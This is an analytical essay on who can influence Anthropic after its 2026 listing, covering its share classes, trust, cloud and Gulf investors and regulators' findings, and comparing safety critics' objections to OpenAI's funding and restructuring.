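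MGX would have little voting power even if all its shares were Class A. Its $20 billion gain implies a stake worth roughly $25 billion, or about 2% of Anthropic's shares. As Class A shares, these would carry less than 2% of the general vote. If the founders were deadlocked and the Class A shareholders decided the matter, MGX would have about 3% of their votes.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because the directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public interest but are not accountable to the public. The trustees choose their successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. One seat is vacant, and the four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

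Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, noted that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they act mainly by choosing directors. In October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break most ties. Under the charter then in force, the trust also received advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so an investor would have found it hard to obtain such a model without the trustees knowing.

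The trust can protect Anthropic from its investors only if the investors can't get rid of it. For years it was unclear whether they could. The trust's designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a supermajority of stockholders could override the trustees and that the required supermajority would grow over time. AI Lab Watch, a website that assessed AI companies' safety practices, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a law paper's argument that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

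loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. The prospectus filed later that month gave outsiders a better view. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

If that is right, insiders can overrule the trust, and Amazon and Google have no part in the decision. But insiders own stock too, including many employees and the founders, who each hold about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. A dispute with a major supplier could cost them a lot of money, so they might want to settle it even though the supplier has no vote.

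### How pressure could work

OpenAI's board had legal control of the company when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but it still lost the fight over who should run it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and to employees who wanted to follow him, which made the employees' threat to leave believable. If the trust's directors ever fired Amodei, Amazon or Google could make Anthropic's staff the same offer, and nothing in the share structure would stop them.

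Contracts can also give an investor influence that its shares do not. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO*, compared Anthropic's arrangements to Microsoft's 1997 purchase of non-voting Apple stock. As part of that deal, Apple made Microsoft's Internet Explorer the default web browser on its computers.

**Future funding.** An investor with plenty of cash can influence a company that hopes to raise more money from it. This is the main route open to the Gulf funds, and it is the "soft power" that Amodei acknowledged in the memo. Before a large round, a fund could tell Anthropic that it was disappointed by an essay, without making any threat.

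The listing made this much less effective. With the proceeds, Anthropic had roughly $248 billion in cash, more than three times the compute and other bills due in the year to September 2027. The company can also sell more shares on the stock market, so a state fund would gain much more influence only if the share price collapsed.

Google, Amazon and AMD have all agreed to invest more if certain conditions are met. No Gulf fund is known to have such an agreement. These investors can also influence Anthropic without threatening it, because they don't have to invest the money if Anthropic misses the target. An investor has the most leverage when Anthropic narrowly misses and asks the investor to waive the condition, since the investor can then ask for something in return.

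Up to $27.5 billion of this money remains, equal to about a ninth of Anthropic's cash after the listing. Anthropic can still request $10 billion from Google, according to Zinner, down from a larger amount before Google's purchase at the listing. Amazon has $15 billion left to invest, and AMD has up to $2.5 billion, which depends on Anthropic deploying AMD's chips. Missing a milestone would hurt, but Anthropic could manage without the money.

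The cloud companies probably have their greatest leverage through the compute they supply. Amazon could deliver new capacity late, give other customers the newest chips or demand worse terms when a contract comes up for renewal. It could do these things more easily than switch off Anthropic's servers, which is unlikely because it would breach Amazon's contract and damage its own investment. Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers may favour other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Microsoft, for example, has a large stake in OpenAI.

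Using several suppliers reduces the danger, but engineers need time to move a model from one company's chips to another's. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, wanted the prospectus to include a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029, and treated the lack of such a plan as a risk for investors.

A Gulf fund would have similar leverage if it owned data centres that Anthropic rented, because it could refuse to renew the lease. This would apply even to data centres in the United States. In October 2025 a group including MGX agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion.

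The cloud companies could pressure Anthropic by raising their marketplace fees, recommending their own models to customers or making Claude harder to find. Anthropic could direct some customers to another marketplace or sell to them itself, though a business that has committed its budget to Google's cloud may not want to move. Gulf governments have less power over Anthropic's sales. They could encourage state-linked firms such as G42 to stop buying Claude, but Anthropic probably earns far less from those firms than through any of the large marketplaces.

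The cloud companies could use what they learn about Anthropic's prices and compute orders to undercut it or time a product launch, and Anthropic might never discover why it had lost a sale. MGX does not sell a competing model, but it could compare what Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI told their investors. This advantage is smaller now that Anthropic is listed, because US rules generally bar listed companies from giving important information to selected shareholders before making it public.

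The contracts give suppliers rights they could use to put pressure on Anthropic but, as Zinner cautioned, the existence of these rights is not evidence that a supplier has done so.

One episode suggests that investors without votes could also influence the company through the government. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them worldwide in response. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised security concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models with senior officials that week, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report that relied on one anonymous source.

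Jassy was one of several technology leaders to raise concerns, and he may have been worried only about security. The report does not show that he asked for the order or caused it. But if the account is accurate, an investor with a huge stake in Anthropic's success was willing to take a complaint about its products to the government. Gulf rulers can also reach senior American officials.

### What competition authorities found

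Both groups of investors have legal reasons to limit their formal rights. American companies generally have to notify the government before buying a large block of voting shares in another company, but not when the shares have no vote. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review even a foreign investor's small stake in a company with sensitive technology if the stake comes with a board seat, access to secret technical information or a role in important decisions. A foreign fund that avoids those rights is less likely to face a review. An investor's lack of formal rights is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't want influence.

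Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024. The CMA can treat a deal as a merger if it is large enough in Britain and gives the investor "material influence", meaning the ability to affect the other company's commercial policy without controlling it.

In September 2024 the CMA decided that it could not pursue Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies did not have a large enough combined share of any market. It therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had influence. Two months later it cleared Google because it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

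The Google decision is the best official evidence for Anthropic's side, but it is old. Google had invested at most about $3 billion by then, compared with $33 billion by the listing, and had not yet signed its current compute contract. The ground for the Amazon decision probably no longer applies. Britain has since raised its turnover threshold to £100 million, but Anthropic's worldwide revenue was more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and it would exceed the threshold if just 0.4% of that came from Britain.

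In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They found that the investors had various rights to be consulted, exercise some control or require exclusivity. The AI companies had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services, and the investors could receive sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for AI companies to change suppliers and for competitors to get compute.

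This supports the idea that a company can gain influence by contract. But the staff studied three partnerships together, so some of the strongest rights may come from Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. The staff did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

The Justice Department came closest to forcing a change when it proposed in November 2024 that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The proposal followed a court ruling that Google had an illegal monopoly in online search. Anthropic told the court that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage. In March 2025 the department dropped the request, without finding that Google lacked influence over Anthropic. It said a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a changing industry, and asked instead for notice of Google's future AI investments.

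Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about conflicts of interest with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Companies list possible dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that any of the three has harmed Anthropic. In the week of the listing, Lina Khan, who had opened the inquiry as chair of the FTC, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. She was commenting on the incentives and offered no new evidence that the companies had pressured Anthropic.

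### Before and after Gulf funds bought shares

A natural place to look for Gulf investors' influence on Anthropic is its views on Gulf data centres and chip exports. QIA bought its first shares in September 2025, and MGX bought new shares in February 2026.

| Subject | Before September 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in the Gulf | Amodei told staff Anthropic would not build any | Amodei saw some arguments for them but advised caution about very large ones |
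| Chip exports to the Gulf | Anthropic supported limits, with exceptions for secure sites | Its 2026 policy paper named no Gulf state |
| Chip exports to China | Anthropic supported strict controls | It continued to do so, and Amodei backed two bills to tighten them |
| Anthropic's own compute in the Gulf | None known | None known |

Amodei's January 2026 essay discussed what countries should allow, while the memo discussed what Anthropic would do, so the differences between them on data centres don't necessarily show even a slight softening. Four months after Qatar bought shares, he also ranked non-democratic countries with large data centres among the main threats in the essay. A company trying to please Gulf investors would probably have left that out.

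The change on chip exports is more noticeable. In April 2025 Anthropic advised the US government to keep the Biden administration's limits on exports to a large group of countries that included the UAE and Qatar. It suggested that countries in the group with very secure data centres could get more chips through agreements between governments, but it also wanted to lower the number of chips that buyers in the group could get without a licence. In its May 2026 policy paper it concentrated on China. Gulf investors had reason to welcome that, but President Trump had scrapped the Biden rule before Amodei wrote the memo, so Anthropic had a good reason to move on to other proposals.

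Anthropic's largest known compute contracts are all with American companies: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and Broadcom. It is not known to train models in the Gulf. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft have cloud data centres there, and Amodei's promise was about sites that Anthropic builds. A complete check would also have to establish whether any of these companies runs Claude from a Gulf data centre for a customer.

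Anthropic's positions have changed little, but this is weak evidence that the Gulf funds have no influence. They may not have asked for anything yet. MGX bought new shares only nine months before the listing, when many other investors wanted to buy, so it was in a poor position to make demands. The funds could also influence what Anthropic leaves unsaid. For example, someone might cut a criticism of the UAE from a draft. Outsiders can't know what the company would have said without Gulf shareholders.

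Seeing no clear change by now is only weak evidence that the Gulf funds have no influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing no clear change was 80% if the funds had real influence and 95% if they had none. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely would then lower their estimate of the chance of influence only from 50% to 46%.

The chipmaker Nvidia is a better test because it wants to sell more chips to China, which conflicts directly with Anthropic's policy. Nvidia committed $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and in June he backed the two export bills. If there was only a 50% chance that Anthropic would have kept its position under real pressure from Nvidia, the same calculation would lower the chance of influence from 50% to about 34%. This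 is better evidence of independence, but Amodei had publicly tied his reputation to this policy. An investor might have more success with a request that nobody outside the company would notice.

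## What safety critics objected to in OpenAI's funding

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, four years before Anthropic first took money from a large technology company. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had also sold a stake to MGX, agreed to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and raised money from investors who wanted it to change its legal structure. Safety critics objected to some of this, and their writings from the time show which standards they applied.

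### Microsoft's investment and the limits on it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million in donations. In 2019 its leaders decided they needed billions of dollars for compute, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board kept control. Investors had to agree that OpenAI's charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake.

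OpenAI also capped investors' profits. *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, a March 2025 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, put the cap at 100 times the investment, based on an unnamed outsider's account. Someone who invested $1 million could get back at most $100 million, and the nonprofit would own everything above that.

Microsoft also accepted a contract that gave it no right to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could therefore tell anyone worried about Microsoft's money that its investors had agreed to put their own interests second. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress much the same in May 2023, listing nonprofit control, the profit caps and the nonprofit's authority over AGI among the company's safeguards.

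Some of OpenAI's best-known critics thought these were good safeguards. In April 2025 more than 30 academics, campaigners and former OpenAI employees published Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They wrote that OpenAI had carefully chosen the 2019 structure to manage the conflict between investors and its mission. They objected that OpenAI might now give up the limits, not that Microsoft had invested. They cited a Financial Times report that the two companies had discussed removing the restriction on AGI.

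The next month, *The flywheels are spinning*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, relayed a report that Microsoft had offered to reduce its equity in OpenAI in exchange for access to models beyond 2030. By the signatories' reasoning, this could have made matters worse because it would have given Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology, even though anyone worried only about Microsoft's stake would have welcomed the offer.

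### Money that depended on restructuring

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. Some investors made their money conditional on a change to OpenAI's structure, according to Astral Codex Ten. Part of the round that the Japanese investment company SoftBank led in 2025 also depended on restructuring. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI said investors in its latest rounds had insisted on being able to withdraw some commitments, or take money back with interest, if it failed to "simplify its capital structure".

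In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic. The new company would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in areas such as health and education. Not for Private Gain listed six safeguards that the plan would remove or put in doubt.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 proposal |
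|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Yes | No |
| Attorneys general can enforce the directors' duty to the mission | Yes | No |
| Profits above the cap go to the nonprofit | Yes | Reportedly not |
| Most directors are independent | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | Not by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it | Yes | Unknown |

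Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who signed the letter, was most worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created", according to the Associated Press article *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*.

Alexander's post used invented figures to explain why the change was worth so much to investors. Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion under nonprofit control and $100 billion without it. A new company offers the nonprofit 40% of its own shares in exchange for OpenAI. Once the deal closes, those shares are worth $40 billion, so the nonprofit seems to have made $10 billion. The new company's other owners have gained $60 billion without paying anything.

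By this reasoning the nonprofit could receive more than OpenAI was worth under the old structure and still get a poor deal. Altman had suggested $40 billion, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder with a competing company, offered $97.4 billion.

The signatories thought no price would be enough, because the nonprofit could not buy comparable influence over AGI with the proceeds. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

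OpenAI replied that it needed the change to compete. In the court filing, it said all its significant competitors could offer ordinary shares to investors and staff. In a letter to California's attorney general in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) called its charitable mission its "North Star" and said it had changed its structure over time to pursue that mission while competing with companies focused on private gain.

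Two months later, Amodei gave a similar reason for seeking Gulf money, that a lab with good intentions must keep up with its competitors. The signatories answered that OpenAI's mission was for AGI to benefit everyone, whoever built it. They said that if OpenAI feared a Chinese company would build AGI first, it could give its compute and staff to another American lab.

They wrote that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard and had benefited from being a charity. They did not argue that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly. Their case is therefore weaker against a lab that was never a charity, though critics can still fault such a lab for letting investors weaken whatever safeguards it has.

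In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", which they billed, according to Fortune (2025), as the most comprehensive collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leaders and culture. Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) raised the same concern as the signatories, that restructuring would weaken OpenAI's legal obligations. It also accused Altman of repeatedly lying to board members, a charge about his character that would matter whoever the investors were.

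The critics won much of what they wanted. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, which Not for Private Gain (2025) called a possible step in the right direction. The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to oppose the final version. One requires directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a "substantial improvement" on the original plan but said the restructuring was still contrary to OpenAI's mission.

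Mowshowitz was less satisfied, mainly because the final version removed the profit caps. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he argued that most of the money OpenAI might make would come in scenarios where its profits exceed $1 trillion. The charge of theft depends heavily on those scenarios. Under a 100-fold cap, an investor who bought in at the October 2024 valuation would have reached the limit only when OpenAI was worth nearly $16 trillion. Later investors may have had lower caps, which would make the loss to the nonprofit more likely.

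### MGX's stake and Stargate

MGX was one of the main backers of the October 2024 round, according to Phenomenal World. Critics could have noticed MGX's involvement, because Fortune (2024) had reported rumours of the talks about a week earlier.

In January 2025 MGX also became one of the four initial equity funders of Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project, alongside SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI. The partners said they would start spending $100 billion immediately and intended to invest $500 billion over four years. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

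Mowshowitz reviewed the project at length in *Stargate AI-1* (2025). He quoted the passage that names MGX and joked about SoftBank's tendency to overspend, but he did not comment on MGX, and his objections were to other things.

Mowshowitz doubted that the partners had the money, since they had only said that they intended to invest it. In July 2023 OpenAI had pledged 20% of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and Fortune reported in May 2024 that it had never delivered. Mowshowitz asked whether safety research would get 20% of Stargate and concluded that it would not. The pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so a fifth of Stargate would have been a new commitment, but the complaint that OpenAI had not kept the old one still stands.

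Mowshowitz most feared a race to build systems smarter than people. The combination of Stargate, nationalistic talk from American companies and new competition from China alarmed him, and he expected developers to move as fast as they could, with almost no margin for error. He didn't think Stargate's $500 billion was an extraordinary sum for a frontier lab, and pointed out that Microsoft was already spending $80 billion a year on data centres.

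He also thought Altman had been inconsistent. Altman had once argued for building AGI early, before the world had a large stock of spare chips that could make progress dangerously sudden, but he was now helping to build that stock. Not for Private Gain made a similar complaint, that Altman had said it might become important to limit the world's supply of compute while he privately sought trillions of dollars to expand it.

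That was also the only place where the signatories mentioned the involvement of foreign states. They wrote that Altman had tried to arrange the expansion with "U.S. adversaries", citing a February 2024 Wall Street Journal report. The report described talks with investors including the UAE government, which Washington treats as a partner, so "adversaries" was too strong. The signatories objected to building computing infrastructure with such governments. They did not mention MGX's stake in OpenAI, and neither did Alexander's post.

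At least one writer did single out MGX. Coffey, who publishes a small activist newsletter, objected to foreign ownership of AI infrastructure in the United States and complained that the Stargate announcement had barely mentioned the fund. Others may have objected on social media or in interviews. But MGX's money wasn't a major complaint for the best-known critics of OpenAI's funding, and OpenAI had little reason to defend it. The company presented Stargate as a way to secure American leadership in AI.

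The critics left out a stronger argument against MGX. MGX had invested in a round where some investors demanded that OpenAI adopt a new structure. If MGX was among them, an authoritarian government was helping to push OpenAI's nonprofit aside. It is not known whether MGX set that condition, but people who were already asking the attorneys general to investigate investor pressure had good reason to ask whether it did.

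### The Abu Dhabi data centre

Critics said much more about data centres in the Gulf. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi with G42 and several other partners, including Oracle and Nvidia. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the first 200 megawatts would start up in 2026, the UAE would invest in Stargate's American sites, and people throughout the UAE would get access to ChatGPT.

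IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025) reported that one gigawatt can run roughly a million of Nvidia's best chips and that the partners had not disclosed the data center's cost. The data center was the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus.

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, had set out the main objection 11 months earlier in *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the race to build AGI. He feared, as Amodei later did, that Middle Eastern dictatorships might seize the largest AI data centres on their soil and run AGI themselves. He also warned that people with physical access to a site could more easily steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and might pass them to China. Even an unspoken threat to do either would give the government power over the company.

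Aschenbrenner was much less worried about making chips abroad than about building AGI data centres there. He compared foreign chipmaking to having uranium deposits in another country, and a foreign AGI data centre to storing nuclear weapons there.

He referred only to rumours that some companies were betting on the Middle East, and did not name OpenAI. But he answered the usual argument for building there, which is that the Gulf can supply electricity quickly. He calculated that about 1,200 new gas wells and $100 billion of power plants could supply a 100-gigawatt cluster in the United States, a hundred times the size of OpenAI's Abu Dhabi site. He thought the real obstacles were permits and climate commitments, and he wanted America to build enormous data centres as soon as possible, which was what Mowshowitz feared. So a critic could object strongly to Abu Dhabi without objecting to Stargate's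 speed.

Mowshowitz wrote an essay about the Gulf in May 2025, after the Trump administration had agreed to chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In the essay, which ChinaTalk also published, he argued that chip controls should prevent China from either obtaining the chips or using them remotely. He thought remote use was the more likely problem, and he objected to giving authoritarian governments influence over the future in exchange for electricity and money.

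But Mowshowitz thought a strict enough agreement might be acceptable. It could let Gulf states earn a return on their investments and use some compute locally, provided they did not control the rest. Two months later, Amodei was also willing to let Gulf rulers profit from AI, but he was less open than Mowshowitz to building data centres there.

Transformer's coverage that month was mostly reporting. It noted that nobody outside the talks knew what security guarantees the governments had agreed to, or whether they matched the Biden administration's requirements. It also reported a Trump official's warning that the world's most powerful AI training site in 2029 might be in the UAE. It mentioned OpenAI only because the company was reportedly negotiating a deal.

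Policy researchers had the same difficulty with secrecy. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that the administration might not have settled some of the crucial details. Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised anyone judging such deals to look at the number of chips, who would benefit, the security measures and each side's concessions. Much of this information belonged to the two governments, so OpenAI is only partly to blame for keeping it from the public.

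OpenAI replied to concerns about the Gulf by stressing that it had worked closely with the American government. It described its programme of partnerships with foreign governments as "rooted in democratic values" and said the UAE project would help an ally get AI responsibly and securely. American involvement partly answers Aschenbrenner's objection, because the government can withhold chips if it dislikes the security arrangements, but it has much less control once the chips are in Abu Dhabi.

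The appeal to democratic values is weaker because the UAE is not a democracy. The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* questioned whether versions of ChatGPT adapted for governments like the UAE's would still freely discuss political dissent or women's rights.

Aschenbrenner concentrated on what a host government might do to a data centre, but that government's enemies can destroy one too. Phenomenal World recounts that Iran later bombed Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, during the war that began in 2026.

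### Five standards

The objections to OpenAI's funding amount to five standards that someone could apply to any lab.

| Standard | A lab fails it if |
|---|---|
| Do not place powerful compute under authoritarian governments | such a government could seize the hardware, steal models from it or shut it down |
| Do not let investors weaken the body that guards the mission | investors obtain a loss of independence or legal power for that body as a condition of funding |
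| Do not let capital speed the race | the money brings more capable models sooner, without enough extra safety work to make up for it |
| Do not break promises about money | the lab drops a public commitment about profits, ownership or how it will use its compute |
| Disclose the terms | outsiders cannot find out what investors received or what conditions they set |

The standards on compute and on who guards the mission concern what a lab gives investors in return for money. The investor's identity matters to the compute standard but hardly to the mission standard, since a pension fund that demanded an end to nonprofit control would do as much damage as a Gulf investor that did.

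The standard on racing applies to money from any source. It is the hardest to test because critics rarely specify how much safety work would make up for the added speed. All the leading labs fail it if it is applied strictly, so it is little help in judging which of them has behaved worst.

The standards on promises and disclosure concern the lab's own conduct. Judging labs only on whether they keep their promises would favour those that had promised little or nothing. OpenAI's critics partly avoided this problem by also arguing that the safeguards it wanted to drop were good ones.

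None of the five standards forbids selling shares to an authoritarian government. Leading critics said a lot about data centres in the Gulf and about OpenAI's restructuring, but very little about MGX's stake in OpenAI. A critic who ignored that stake can consistently ignore MGX's stake in Anthropic, but would need to point to a relevant difference, such as Anthropic's earlier warnings about authoritarian governments, before condemning Anthropic for selling shares to MGX.

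## Whether Anthropic's funding met the same objections

If OpenAI's best-known critics held Anthropic to the same standards, they should have had little objection when MGX bought shares in Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but should have objected if Anthropic let investors weaken its safeguards or put its compute in the Gulf.

### The same writers on both companies

The fairest comparison uses writers who covered both companies. Mowshowitz wrote at length about Stargate, OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's prospectus. The newsletter Transformer reported on both companies' fundraising, and two of its issues are directly relevant to Gulf money. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* came out on 25 July 2025, five days after Amodei sent the memo. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* came out in late January 2026 and opened with Shakeel Hashim's reply to Amodei's new essay on the dangers of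 powerful AI. The April 2025 open letter *Not for Private Gain* gives the views of a larger group of critics, but only on OpenAI.

| Event | Who commented | How soon | How much | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX buys OpenAI shares, October 2024 | Not for Private Gain | Six months | No mention of the stake | None |
| MGX helps to fund Stargate, January 2025 | Mowshowitz | Within days | A long post, with MGX only in a quotation | Critical of Stargate, silent on MGX |
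| Anthropic decides to seek Gulf money, July 2025 | Transformer | Five days | One line | None |
| Qatar's fund buys Anthropic shares, September 2025 | Transformer | Four months | One sentence on Gulf investment | At odds with Amodei's warnings |
| Microsoft invests in OpenAI, 2019 | Not for Private Gain | Six years | Part of a long letter | Acceptable under the original limits |
| Anthropic's filing sets out Amazon's and Google's stakes, October 2026 | Mowshowitz | Two days | A section on ownership | Not among his ten main points |
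| OpenAI restructures, 2025 | Mowshowitz | As OpenAI completed it | A full post | "Theft" |
| Anthropic files to go public, October 2026 | Mowshowitz | Two days | A review in 35 sections | Mixed |
| Anthropic reportedly plans to go public | Transformer | Nine months before the filing | One sentence | Will weaken its governance |
| OpenAI reportedly plans to go public | Transformer | In the same issue | Brief news items | None |

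Two writers and one letter represent only part of the safety community. Critics also argue on social media and in private, so someone who raised no objection in these sources may have done so elsewhere. Critics could also fairly write less about Anthropic, because a share sale with no known conditions deserves less attention than a plan to change who controls OpenAI. A writer who used an argument against one company and dropped it for the other would be better evidence of a double standard.

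### Gulf shareholders

Transformer reported in one line that Amodei planned to seek money from the UAE and Qatar, and quoted his remark about bad people benefiting. In the same list, it gave one line to the news that two investment firms, Founders Fund and Dragoneer, had each committed more than $1 billion to OpenAI's $40 billion round, and another to the news that Musk's xAI was raising $12 billion. The Anthropic item was therefore probably short because of the list's format, and the quotation reflected poorly on Anthropic. The issue also reported that Anthropic had outspent OpenAI on lobbying that spring, by $910,000 to $620,000.

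Still, the memo was more newsworthy than most funding stories, because chief executives rarely tell their staff that a deal will enrich dictators. WIRED gave it a full article, *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, and Futurism treated it as a sign that even AI companies that had "banked on ethical practices" were abandoning them. Transformer, a newsletter for people worried about AI, could easily have found room for a paragraph, but its initial reaction was muted. Lack of space may be part of the explanation, because that week's lead story was the Trump administration's plan for AI policy, which affected every lab.

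Hashim was much harsher in an essay six months later. The main complaint was that Amodei's policy proposals were too timid for the catastrophes Amodei described. Amodei wanted transparency laws first and binding rules later, although he thought powerful AI might be only a year or two away. Hashim called this "negligently risky" and said Anthropic had previously watered down bills. On Gulf money, Hashim wrote that Amodei warned about non-democratic countries with large data centres while "working to enrich those countries by letting them invest in his company".

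Hashim, a safety critic, made this accusation of inconsistency before MGX had bought any new shares from Anthropic. The Intercept (2026) made the same accusation at much greater length that June. Hashim did not explain how a shareholder's profits would increase the danger from data centres. The profits could help pay for a data centre, but a short essay on another subject had little room for that argument.

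OpenAI got easier treatment in that issue. Transformer reported without comment that OpenAI was about to raise up to $100 billion, including money from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The difference doesn't show bias against Anthropic, because Hashim was answering an essay by Amodei and the three expected OpenAI investors didn't include a Gulf fund. Transformer also reported without comment that Anthropic was on track to raise $20 billion, but it probably wasn't shielding Anthropic, since the issue led with an attack on the company's chief executive.

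Mowshowitz had set out his view of Gulf deals before the memo. When the American government agreed in May 2025 to sell huge numbers of chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, he wrote in *AI #117* that the agreement could be "anything from reasonable to civilizational suicide", depending on the security arrangements and other details. In his essay that month, he was willing to let Gulf states earn a return on AI investments if they did not control the compute.

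By that standard, MGX's shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI are acceptable. None of the ten main points in Mowshowitz's review of the Anthropic prospectus concerns Gulf investors. The review has a separate section on who owns the company, so the list shows his priorities, not all his views. The omission of Gulf investors from the list is consistent with what he wrote in 2025, when MGX's role in Stargate did not trouble him.

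Other safety critics did hold the Gulf money against Anthropic. Contributors to the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, have cited it as a sign that the company is drifting from its mission. They usually mention it alongside other complaints, such as Anthropic having advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

Some people on LessWrong disputed these complaints. One objection was that calling a company untrustworthy means little unless the critic compares it with other AI labs, or with companies in general. That is fair, and it would apply equally to critics of OpenAI. The reply was that a company can be judged by its own words when it makes an explicit commitment and then breaks it. This reply works well for broken promises, but it is weaker for the Gulf shares because Anthropic is not known to have promised to refuse them.

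### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

*Not for Private Gain* accepted Microsoft's investment in OpenAI because of the limits that came with it, including the cap on investors' profits. Anthropic has never capped what Amazon or Google can earn, so it could not break a promise to limit their profits.

But the signatories also argued that OpenAI's limits were good in themselves. If so, a company that never had them lacks something valuable. Amazon's convertible notes give an idea of how much difference a cap on returns could make. At the $83 offering price, the shares Amazon can get for the notes were worth about 25 times what it had lent. A cap of 100 times, like the one reported for OpenAI's early investors, would not take effect until Anthropic's shares reached $337, valuing the company at about $6.1 trillion. A cap of 20 times would already have taken effect, and about $29 billion of Amazon's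 gain would have gone to someone else.

If Anthropic made the enormous profits that Mowshowitz had in mind when he defended OpenAI's caps, all of them would belong to its shareholders. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of only their own holdings, and they will choose who receives the money.

A critic can reply that taking something from a charity is worse than never having given it anything. A man who promises half his lottery winnings to a hospital and then keeps them has done wrong in a way that his neighbour, who won the same amount and promised nothing, has not. That justifies being angrier with OpenAI. But critics who wanted the caps mainly so that the wealth from AI would reach the public should want them at Anthropic too, because the hospital could use the neighbour's money just as well.

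The other worry about Microsoft was that it could pressure OpenAI without a board seat, and some safety critics extended this worry to Anthropic. After Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, one EA Forum user argued that Microsoft's main competitors would probably have, or fight for, similar power over their own AI labs. Google and Amazon were the obvious candidates. A later complaint on the forum was that Anthropic had moved from cautious research towards selling models to Amazon and the military. These critics were less prominent than the people who signed the letter about OpenAI, but they objected to both companies for the same reason.

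By 2026 large technology companies were investing in nearly every leading lab, and such deals had become routine news. Transformer reported in January that Amazon might put up to $50 billion into OpenAI. That was nearly three times what Amazon had invested in Anthropic by the time it went public. Transformer did not discuss how the deal might affect either company's independence.

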